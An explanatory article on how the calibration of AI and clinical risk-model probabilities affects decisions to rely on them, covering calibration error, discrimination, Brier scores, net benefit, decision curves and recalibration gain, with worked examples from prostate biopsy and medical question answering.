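# When better calibration improves decisions to rely on AI

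## What calibration is and where a decision to rely comes in

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days it gives a 30% chance of rain. The idea comes from forecasting, and medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers now apply it to AI systems, many of which attach a percentage to their output.

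A clinician who sees an AI output marked "90%" can follow it, check it first by ordering a test or asking a colleague, or set it aside and decide for herself. Suppose an audit finds that outputs marked 90% are right 86% of the time, and the developer corrects the label. The correction may not change her decision. If she follows any output with at least an 80% chance of being right, she will follow this one under either label, and if she requires 95%, she will check it under either label. The correction changes her decision only if she pays attention to the number and her requirement lies between 86% and 90%.

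Results on medical examination questions also leave the matter open. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested two models on 1,373 questions: OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Sol and TypeSafe AI's Jev, which picks among fixed options and gives each a probability. GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 90% to 93.2% of its answers, and 85.9% of those were right. Jev gave a probability that high to only 52.9% of its answers, and 93.4% of those were right. Over all answers, the average gap between stated probability and share correct was 0.063 for Jev and 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol.

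Jev is better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, but when the researchers accepted roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, about the same share were right (93.9% for Jev and 94.2% for GPT-6 Sol). GPT-6 Sol's higher overall accuracy (82.7% against 74.8%) made up for its worse calibration. A hospital that sets its confidence cut-off from its own records would therefore have gained nothing from Jev's better calibration. A clinician who takes the confidence percentages at face value is at greater risk from poor calibration. Only 41.1% of the answers that GPT-6 Sol marked between 80% and 90% were right, though fewer than 7% of its answers fell in that range.

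### Event risk and stated confidence

A "90%" on a screen can be either an event risk or a stated confidence. Event risk is the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop it. For example, the ADNEX model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Stated confidence is the probability an AI gives that its own answer is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as the "probability of correctness". Chatbots give a stated confidence when asked how sure they are. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer 2,000 medical questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

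For a yes-or-no question, the risk of an outcome can be converted into confidence in an answer. A 10% risk of malignancy is the same forecast as "benign" with 90% confidence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as the usual recommended cut-off for choosing advanced cancer surgery over a conservative operation. This patient is therefore exactly at the cut-off, although "benign, 90%" sounds like a patient to leave alone. The conversion fails with more than two possible answers, because 60% confidence in one diagnosis leaves open how the other 40% divides among the alternatives, and one of those may be dangerous.

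Some percentages are best read neither as probabilities nor as judgments about how much risk justifies acting. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish study of 249,402 breast screenings, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) used a commercial system that gives each mammogram an abnormality score from 0% to 100%. In two of their three simulated workflows, the cut-off for recalling a woman was 80.99%. The researchers chose that figure to match the specificity of the human first readers (the share of healthy women they correctly passed), not because anyone had decided that an 81% risk of cancer was the right point for recall. A score used this way only has to rank the mammograms well.

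The discussion below starts with event risk, because medical statisticians have worked out in detail how much a risk estimate is worth to someone who must act on it. It then turns to stated confidence. Applying findings about event risk to stated confidence needs some care, because Boie and colleagues warn that predictive decision-support systems may need quite different calibration from language models that give advice.

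### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every probability v it gives, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases given that probability. For stated confidence, the event is that the answer is correct, so about 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of cases and does not determine the probability for any single case. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated forecaster may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%. These forecasts don't contradict each other because each number averages over a different set of days.

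In their umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, so the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone whose only information is a calibrated forecast can apply this rule to it directly. With a miscalibrated forecast, they would first have to find out how often it actually rains after a forecast of 10%.

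To check calibration, researchers sort cases into bins by stated probability and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. Computer scientists call this plot a reliability diagram, and medical statisticians call it a calibration plot. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that, in that bin, the event happened less often than stated. The plot alone doesn't show how many cases are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few cases.

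The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ wₖ |qₖ − pₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of cases in bin k, pₖ is the average stated probability and qₖ is the observed frequency. The example is a hypothetical model that assesses 100 patients.

| Stated risk | Patients | Patients with the event | Observed frequency | Gap | Weight × gap |
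|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. This value depends partly on the bin boundaries, and it doesn't show which gaps would matter to a doctor.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the event above cases without it, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.71, with ties counted as half.

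The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a validation study of 894 women, and Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, even though no woman would then reach the cut-off for advanced surgery. The same problem occurs in milder form in real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

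A model can also be well calibrated but hardly discriminate at all. A model that gave all 100 patients in the example a risk of 42%, the overall event rate, would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Language models can come close to this. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a one-parameter correction reduced the calibration error of the model Jais to a small value, mostly by moving its confidence on nearly every question close to its overall accuracy. Its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones stayed between 0.579 and 0.600. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports an even less informative result from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was asked to find wrist fractures on children's X-rays. It gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and its mean confidence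 was 90.0 for both right and wrong answers. If it had been right on 90% of the images, its confidence would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no more helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Four patterns of miscalibration

Miscalibration commonly takes four forms. Stated probabilities can be too high on average (overestimation), as with NICE Framingham, or too low on average (underestimation), as in the ADNEX validation study, where 23% more women had a malignant tumour than the model's probabilities implied. Probabilities can also be too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and 1, or too close to the average. The invented model above gives probabilities that are too extreme. Its average stated risk equals the event rate of 42%, but its low risks are too low and its high risks are too high. The image classifier in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) sorts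 white blood cells into likely cancerous and healthy ones with 94% accuracy, but its probabilities are closer to the average than that accuracy warrants.

Statisticians measure the two dimensions separately. The calibration intercept is 0 when a model neither over- nor underestimates risk on average, and negative when it overestimates. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of the probabilities is right, and below 1 when they are too extreme. In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues report that a model for obstructive coronary artery disease failed on both measures in patients from Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. They attribute overly extreme risks mainly to overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data. Overestimation often occurs when a hospital adopts a model from a place where the disease is more common.

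Researchers call an AI overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when it falls short. They usually find overconfidence. GPT-6 Sol's average stated probability exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points on every benchmark that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used, and Jev's by 6 to 14. These terms can mislead when the question is yes-or-no. If an AI is overconfident in both its "yes" and its "no" answers, its event risks are too high when it answers "yes" and too low when it answers "no", but they may be right on average.

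### The Brier score

The Brier score covers calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. With ȳ for the overall event rate and the other symbols as before:

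Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first part, reliability, is the calibration error with the gaps squared, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, measures how much the observed frequencies in the bins differ from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it.

For the 100 invented patients, reliability is 0.012, resolution 0.038 and uncertainty 0.244, which gives a Brier score of 0.218. Replacing each stated risk with the observed frequency in its bin would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.206. Resolution would not change, because every patient would stay in the same bin. The model that gives everyone 42% has no calibration error, but it also has no resolution, so its score of 0.244 is worse than the miscalibrated model's 0.218.

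### Relying on an answer

All these measures describe the AI's numbers, whereas reliance is a person acting on the AI's answer instead of checking it or using their own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A clinician may distrust a system and still have to use it. Over-reliance is accepting an incorrect answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

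Under both definitions, whether a person relied appropriately depends on how the case turned out, which is awkward because she had only a probability to go on. Suppose an AI marks 100 answers "90%", and exactly 90 are right. A clinician who follows them all over-relies ten times, though she may have made the best choice open to her each time. If she sets them all aside, she under-relies 90 times. She could also check every answer and catch the ten errors, but the other 90 checks would only confirm what the AI had already given her. Perfect calibration does not settle which of these is best, because ten unchecked errors may be tolerable in a list of billing codes but indefensible in a list of chemotherapy doses. This is why Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 guidance, hold that good calibration and discrimination cannot establish that a model should be used. They ask for a measure that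 also counts the harm of each kind of error, such as net benefit.

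## Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit is the good that comes from acting on a model's positive results, minus the harm of its false alarms. Researchers use the threshold to put both on the same scale so that they can subtract one from the other.

### From harms to a threshold

A urologist deciding whether to biopsy a man's prostate can make two mistakes. If the man has no dangerous cancer, a biopsy puts him through an unnecessary, unpleasant procedure that can cause infection. If he does have dangerous cancer, skipping the biopsy delays his treatment. How likely dangerous cancer must be before a biopsy makes sense depends on how these two harms compare.

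Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, write B for the benefit of intervening on someone who has the disease and C for the harm of intervening on someone who doesn't. If a man's chance of cancer is p, a biopsy has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)C. It therefore pays when

p/(1 − p) ≥ C/B

The threshold t is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

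t/(1 − t) = C/B

The urologist should biopsy any man whose risk is at least t. A threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a urologist who uses it treats the benefit of finding one cancer as nine times the harm of one unnecessary biopsy. (The umbrella example had the same ratio, with losses of 0.9 and 0.1.) At a threshold of 50%, the benefit and the harm would be equal. Only their ratio matters, so the urologist doesn't have to express either one in money or years of life.

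The threshold is lower when a treatment works better. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

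All of this assumes that p is the actual frequency of the disease among such patients, so a miscalibrated model can put patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

### The formula

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin turned this relationship into a way of evaluating models, which they tried out on predictions of whether prostate cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. They wanted a method that needed no data beyond those on which researchers test the model anyway. Their measure is

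NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. Among those with a predicted risk of at least t, TP (true positives) is the number who have the event and FP (false positives) is the number who don't. The threshold t determines both who counts as positive and how much weight a false positive gets. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate to calculate a profit, and t/(1 − t) is the exchange rate between unnecessary biopsies and cancers found.

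A model also has to beat the two default strategies a clinic could use without it, which are to treat all patients or to treat none. Here "treat" can mean any intervention, including a further test. Treating none has a net benefit of 0. Treating all finds every case but also produces every possible false positive, so its net benefit is π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the share of patients who have the event. Both strategies are often used in practice. For example, urologists routinely biopsy men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein measured in the blood), while men with a low level usually have no biopsy.

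### A worked example

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men have cancer, and the urologists have chosen a threshold of 10%. A model estimates a risk of at least 10% for 500 of the men, and 180 of those 500 have cancer.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 180 | 320 | 0.180 − 0.320/9 = 0.144 |
| Biopsy everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111 |
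| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the model has the highest net benefit of the three strategies. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so the model's lead of 0.033 over biopsying everyone is equivalent to finding 33 more cancers per 1,000 men with no more unnecessary biopsies. The 33 is only a conversion, as the model actually finds 20 fewer cancers than biopsying everyone does.

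Where the usual practice is to treat everyone, the 2019 guide recommends expressing the difference as the number of interventions avoided instead. Per 1,000 men, following the model spares 480 healthy men a biopsy but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies, the missed cancers cancel out 180 of the spared biopsies, which leaves 300. The model is therefore as good as a policy that avoids 300 biopsies per 1,000 men without missing any cancer. This result depends on the threshold. The model spares 24 biopsies for each cancer it misses, so biopsying everyone would be better for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 24 unnecessary biopsies, which means a threshold below 4%.

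Net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the event, here 0.2, because the best possible strategy treats every case and nobody else. Kerr and colleagues suggest dividing net benefit by this maximum, since a value such as 0.144 is hard to judge by itself. The model then reaches 72% of the maximum, and biopsying everyone reaches 56%.

Two models can have the same net benefit but require different numbers of biopsies. Another model that found 190 of the cancers and led to 410 unnecessary biopsies would also score 0.144, but the hospital would have to do 600 biopsies instead of 500. If the hospital can't do the extra 100, the net benefit won't reflect that unless the urologists allowed for limited capacity when they set the threshold.

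### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each model and for both default strategies. The simplest case is a test that is either positive or negative. Suppose a blood test is positive in the same 500 men, 180 of them with cancer. Changing the threshold then changes only the exchange rate:

| Threshold | Weight of an unnecessary biopsy | Follow the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
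|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2/3 | −0.033 | −0.333 | 0 |

The best strategy at a given threshold is the one with the highest value in that row. Biopsying everyone is best below 4%, following the test is best from 4% to 36%, and biopsying no one is best above 36%. The lines for the two default strategies always cross where the threshold equals the share of patients with the event, here 20%.

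The figures of 4% and 36% are also the cancer rates among men with a negative and a positive test (20 of 500 and 180 of 500). Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves the general result that a model is better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above t, and better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below t. For a model that gives percentages, the flagged group shrinks as the threshold rises, so a researcher has to recheck both rates at each threshold.

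The second condition is easy to fail. In the 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 100 men with raised PSA, of whom 25 have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men and finds 22 of the cancers, or 88%. But three of the 28 men who test negative also have high-grade cancer, a rate of nearly 11%. At a threshold of 10%, the marker's net benefit is 0.164 and that of biopsying everyone is 0.167. A urologist who uses that threshold would therefore do slightly better to biopsy everyone, while one who required a 20% risk would do better to use the marker.

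Whether the marker is useful therefore depends on which thresholds are reasonable for this decision. Vickers and colleagues consider 5% to 20% reasonable and plot only that range, because no sensible doctor or patient would require, say, an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. They would recommend a model that is best across the whole range, whatever individual doctors and patients prefer. The marker is best only at the higher thresholds in the range, so its value remains unproven except for people known to have those thresholds.

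### Common errors

In 2022, more than 1,500 papers in the medical database PubMed mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts, according to *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023). Van Calster and colleagues compare 32 performance measures and consider a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, one of the few that are essential to report.

The most serious common error is using the curve to choose the threshold. Researchers need to know the intervention's benefits and harms to set a threshold, and a data set of predicted risks and outcomes contains neither. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes the same point against calculating an optimal threshold from such data. As Kerr and colleagues explain, net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit leads to one that is too low.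 Choosing the threshold with the widest gap in net benefit between the model and the default strategies tends to give one that is too high.

The error persists in recent work. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports that net benefit peaked at a threshold of about 50% and infers that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. But a threshold of 50% is right only if an unnecessary intervention is as bad as a missed metastasis, and the curve doesn't show whether it is. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the reasonable thresholds as those between the points where the model's line crosses the two default lines. This definition selects the thresholds at which the model does well, so the model is bound to pass the test.

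*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* is a better example. The researchers decided in advance to interpret the curve only between thresholds of 5% and 30%, for the decision to send a sample to an expert or take more tissue. They also explained that the 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the 30% threshold treats it as about 2.33 times as bad.

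*A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors* (Capogrosso and Vickers, 2019) examined 50 articles that had used decision curve analysis. The reviewers judged that 54% showed an inappropriate range of thresholds, but that 92% contained a correct interpretation of the results. In 61% of the studies that had corrected for overfitting, it was unclear whether the correction extended to the decision curve. For this correction, repeated tenfold cross-validation gave the best results in the simulations in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008). In tenfold cross-validation, researchers fit the model to nine tenths of the patients, predict the risks of the remaining tenth, and rotate until every patient has a prediction.

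### Is the threshold too hard to pin down?

Critics object that the exchange rate is subjective. Few doctors could say offhand how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Vickers and colleagues answer that you can just ask how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer. A doctor who would do at most 10 has a threshold of 10%, and one who would do up to 20 has a threshold of 5%.

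They illustrate this with a urologist who excludes unreasonable thresholds without having to find the one correct threshold. His own threshold for a biopsy is about 10%, though he can imagine colleagues doing one at 6% or 7%. He rules out anything under 5% for two reasons. That is roughly the prevalence of high-grade cancer among 70-year-olds, most of whom never have a biopsy, and about 4% of biopsies lead to an infection. Some older patients might wait until their risk reached 15%, but he can't imagine many refusing a biopsy at more than 20%.

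Their second reply concerns doctors who have no idea what the threshold should be. If nobody knows whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make decisions, and asking about its clinical value is pointless. This seems right, but it doesn't make it easier to agree on a range when doctors' thresholds differ. The hypothetical marker would pass if the range were 12% to 20% but fail at the bottom of a range that starts at 5%, so researchers should fix the range before they see the curve.

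Net benefit assumes that doctors and patients stick to their thresholds, so that a patient whose threshold is 10% has the biopsy only if the predicted risk is at least 10%. But an anxious doctor may recommend one at a lower risk. Vickers and colleagues accept this and suggest adding impact studies, which measure what doctors and patients actually do with a model.

The basic formula also leaves out the burden of obtaining a prediction. Suppose every man needed an MRI scan before the model could estimate his risk. The 2016 paper accounts for this burden using the number of scans a doctor would order to find one cancer if the scan were perfect. If that number is 30, the researcher subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. In the example of 1,000 men, this would eliminate the model's entire advantage over biopsying everyone.

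### Patients with different benefits and costs

Kerr and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the formula gives every patient with the disease the same benefit from treatment and every patient without it the same harm. Older people may be more likely to suffer from surgery, which would give them a higher threshold. A single curve can't account for this difference by showing the net benefit for younger patients at a low threshold and for older patients at a high one.

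They show how this can go wrong with two models and a population made up of two groups, whose thresholds are 40% and 60%. On the curve for the whole population, the first model looks slightly better at both thresholds. Separate curves for the two groups give a different picture:

| Group and threshold | First model | Second model, read from the population curve | Second model, calculated within the group |
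|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 40% | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Second group, 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.191 |

The second model is much worse for the first group and much better for the second. The population curve doesn't show this because the second model gives the two groups different distributions of risk. The first model gives both groups the same distribution, so its population curve is accurate for each.

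The remedy is to draw a separate curve for each group with its own threshold. Kerr and colleagues doubt that the distributions will often match when the thresholds differ. Age, for example, can affect both a patient's risk and how well they would withstand the treatment. They also argue that the curves don't help an individual with a personal threshold, because net benefit describes a policy for a population.

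Vickers and colleagues largely agree with this last point. They describe the decision curve as a research tool for deciding whether doctors should use a model at all, much like the overall result of a drug trial. But they also say the range of thresholds captures differences in patients' preferences. Kerr's example shows the limits of that claim, which holds when the preferences have little to do with risk, as when some people dislike medical procedures more than others.

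### Estimates from a small sample

A decision curve is estimated from a limited number of patients, so its height depends partly on chance. If the worked example had 100 men in the same proportions, the model would leave 50 unflagged, two of them with cancer. If five of those 50 had cancer by chance, the group's cancer rate would be 10%, and at a threshold of 10% the model would be no better than biopsying everyone.

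Statisticians disagree about what to do with this uncertainty. Hoessly recommends showing it, for instance as a confidence band around the curve, and Kerr and colleagues built such bands into their software. The 2019 guide calls statistical significance unimportant in classical decision theory. If one bus takes an average of 30 minutes and another takes 35, someone in a hurry should take the first even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Similarly, a doctor has to decide what to do for each patient, and the best choice is the strategy with the highest estimated net benefit.

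The bus argument works for a choice that can't wait and takes no time or money to change. A hospital that replaces an established practice has to spend both, and it may want to avoid the risk of making things worse. Even the guide says that confidence intervals can help to decide whether more research is necessary. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) addresses the decision more directly, with a method that estimates which strategy is best and the expected loss of net benefit from the remaining uncertainty. Decision-makers still have to decide how much risk they will accept.

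### Cost curves as an alternative

Computer scientists have their own way to plot the consequences of errors, the cost curve, in which lower is better. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared decision curves with one version of it, the Brier curve. The horizontal axis is the same in both. The vertical axis of the Brier curve shows a loss:

Loss(t) = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n]

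FN (false negatives) is the number of patients with the event whom the model doesn't flag. In the worked example, following the model has a loss of 2 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32) = 0.10. Biopsying everyone has a loss of 0.16, and biopsying no one 0.36. The order is the same as for net benefit, and Millard and colleagues prove that it always will be at any single threshold, because either quantity can be calculated from the other:

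NB(t) = π − Loss(t)/(2(1 − t))

The decision curve and the Brier curve can lead to different conclusions only when someone compares or adds values from different thresholds. Net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1, while the harm of a false positive grows with the threshold. The Brier curve fixes the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative at 2, so one falls as the other rises. Neither assumption is generally true. For example, older men have a higher threshold for prostate biopsy, partly because a diagnosis can gain them fewer years of life and partly because complications are more likely. The value of a true positive therefore changes, contrary to net benefit's assumption, and the two costs need not keep the same sum. A total over several thresholds should therefore use costs worked out for the specific case.

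For a single decision with an agreed threshold, the choice between the two plots is a matter of convenience. Net benefit is easier to explain to a doctor because its unit is cancers found. Brier loss is always zero for a perfect model, so it suits tasks where the alternative is close to perfect, such as screening research articles that people would otherwise check by hand. Millard and colleagues also borrow a useful feature of cost curves by adding a line to decision curves that shows the highest net benefit the same model could reach at each threshold if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

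## When a calibration error changes the outcome of a decision

The recalibration gain is the rise in net benefit at a given threshold when the observed frequencies replace the model's stated probabilities. It is the gap between the model's decision curve and the line that Millard and colleagues add above it. At many thresholds the gain is zero even for a badly calibrated model, because the corrected probabilities lead to the same decisions.

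### Two models that underestimate risk

Suppose urologists biopsy men whose cancer risk is above 10%, and they use a model's risk estimates without adjusting them. The model estimates a 30% risk for each of 1,000 men, but 450 of them (45%) have cancer. The urologists biopsy all 1,000 men, as they would have if the model had estimated 45%, so the error of 15 percentage points doesn't change any decision.

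Another model gives 1,000 men a risk of 8%, but 120 of them (12%) have cancer. This time the urologists biopsy no one, so the net benefit is zero. If the model had given 12%, they would have biopsied all 1,000 men, finding 120 cancers and doing 880 unnecessary biopsies. Since nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer, 880 would offset about 98, leaving a net benefit of about 22 true positives per 1,000 men. The model's error of four percentage points eliminated that benefit.

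One model predicts a risk of 8% when the actual risk is 12%, and another predicts 30% when the actual risk is 45%. Both understate the risk by a third. With a decision threshold of 10%, only the first model's error changes the decision, because the threshold lies between its prediction and the actual risk.

### Deriving the recalibration gain

Let p be the stated probability, q the observed frequency among cases with that stated probability, and t the threshold. Acting on one of these cases yields on average q true positives and 1 − q false positives. Its contribution to net benefit is therefore

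q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Not acting contributes 0. Someone who trusts the model acts when p is at least t. After recalibration, the stated probability is q, so the same person acts when q is at least t. That leaves four possibilities:

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | Before recalibration | After recalibration | Gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least t | At least t | Act | Act | 0 |
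| Below t | Below t | Don't act | Don't act | 0 |
| Below t | At least t | Don't act | Act | (q − t)/(1 − t) |
| At least t | Below t | Act | Don't act | (t − q)/(1 − t) |

Recalibration changes the decision only if p and q lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and each such case then gains |q − t|/(1 − t). The recalibration gain is the average over all cases:

Recalibration gain = Σ wₖ |qₖ − t|/(1 − t), summed over the groups with pₖ and qₖ on opposite sides of t

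As before, wₖ is the share of cases in group k. For the 8% model, the formula gives 0.02/0.9, or 22 per 1,000.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for any costs and benefits. It also proves that no rule based only on the stated probability can do better than acting when q is at least t, so the formula gives the largest possible gain from relabelling the probabilities. The researchers tested the formula using six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech data sets, with 11 thresholds from 1% to 99%. They used each model's calibration curve to estimate the gain from recalibration, then recalibrated the model and measured how much its decisions improved. The estimates explained 88% of the variation in the actual gains.

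Once an error has put patients on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss depends on how far their actual risk is from the threshold, not on the size of the error, |q − p|. If the second model had given its 1,000 men a risk of 1% instead of 8%, the loss would still be 22. If 10.1% of the men had cancer, the loss would be only about one net true positive per 1,000, because at that risk a biopsy is hardly better than no biopsy. The calibration error does limit how large the loss can be, since t lies between p and q whenever the decision changes, and so |q − t| can't exceed |q − p|.

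For the 100 invented patients in the calibration table, the gain depends on the threshold. The model gave 40 of them a risk of 10% (observed frequency 20%), 40 a risk of 50% (observed 50%) and 20 a risk of 90% (observed 70%).

| Threshold | Group on the wrong side | Recalibration gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 |
| 15% | Stated 10%, observed 20% | 0.4 × 0.05/0.85 = 0.024 |
| 50% | None | 0 |
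| 80% | Stated 90%, observed 70% | 0.2 × 0.10/0.20 = 0.100 |

Recalibrating this model gains nothing at any threshold from 20% to 70%. The gain at 80% is large partly because it is measured in true positives. At that threshold, one false positive is as bad as four missed true positives, so sparing a few patients unnecessary treatment counts as gaining many true positives.

### Moving the cut-off instead

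Kerr and colleagues describe a model that overestimates risk and is used with a treatment threshold of 6%. Patients with a stated risk of 6% have an event rate of 3%, and those with a stated risk of 12% have an event rate of 6%. Doctors who follow the model will treat everyone with a stated risk between 6% and 12%, although the treatment does these patients more harm than good on average. By the formula, the loss is 32 net true positives per 1,000 patients at a stated risk of 6%, and it falls to zero as the stated risk approaches 12%. Above 12%, the overestimation has no effect on treatment.

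The doctors could correct the percentages, or leave them alone and treat only patients with a stated risk of at least 12%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both remedies lead to the same decisions, provided that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Finding the 12% cut-off requires the same outcome data as correcting the percentages, and the new cut-off fixes decisions for only one threshold.

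Under a similar condition, *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model has the highest net benefit that recalibration can achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. A model used for one decision at an agreed threshold can therefore be miscalibrated everywhere else without losing net benefit, but if doctors use different thresholds, it has to be calibrated over the whole range of those thresholds.

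Recalibration is equivalent to moving the cut-off, so researchers can find the gain from it without fitting a calibration curve. For each threshold, Millard and colleagues hold the exchange rate fixed, try every possible cut-off on the model's scores and keep the highest net benefit. In 10,000 simulated cases, a fifth of them positive, they found that recalibration could substantially raise net benefit at thresholds between 10% and 60%. In a small sample, however, a cut-off may have the highest net benefit by chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest looking for an improvement only if the model's net benefit is more than one standard error below the maximum.

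### What recalibration cannot recover

Recalibration treats everyone with the same stated probability alike. Suppose the 1,000 men with a stated risk of 8% consist of 500 whose risk is 4% and 500 whose risk is 20%. Their average risk is still 12%, so after recalibration the urologists biopsy all of them and gain 22 net true positives. If the urologists could tell the two groups apart, they would biopsy only the men whose risk is 20% and gain 56.

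Patients given the same stated probability can have different actual risks, a spread that Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the grouping loss. It matters most when the patients' average risk is close to the decision threshold, since some of them are then likely to be above it and others below. Miscalibration typically matters more when the average is further from the threshold but the stated probability is on the wrong side of it. A recalibration gain of zero therefore doesn't mean that a model's decisions are as good as they could be. To improve them further, developers need a model that uses more of what is known about each patient.

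### When the threshold is wrong

The derivation also assumes that the threshold reflects the actual harms and benefits of acting. Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, show what can happen if it doesn't, using models that identify people at high risk of cardiovascular disease, who then receive statins. If a treatment costs almost nothing and helps even people at low risk, the rational policy is to treat everyone. If a guideline nevertheless sets a high threshold, a model that overestimates risk will do more good than a calibrated one because more people get the treatment.

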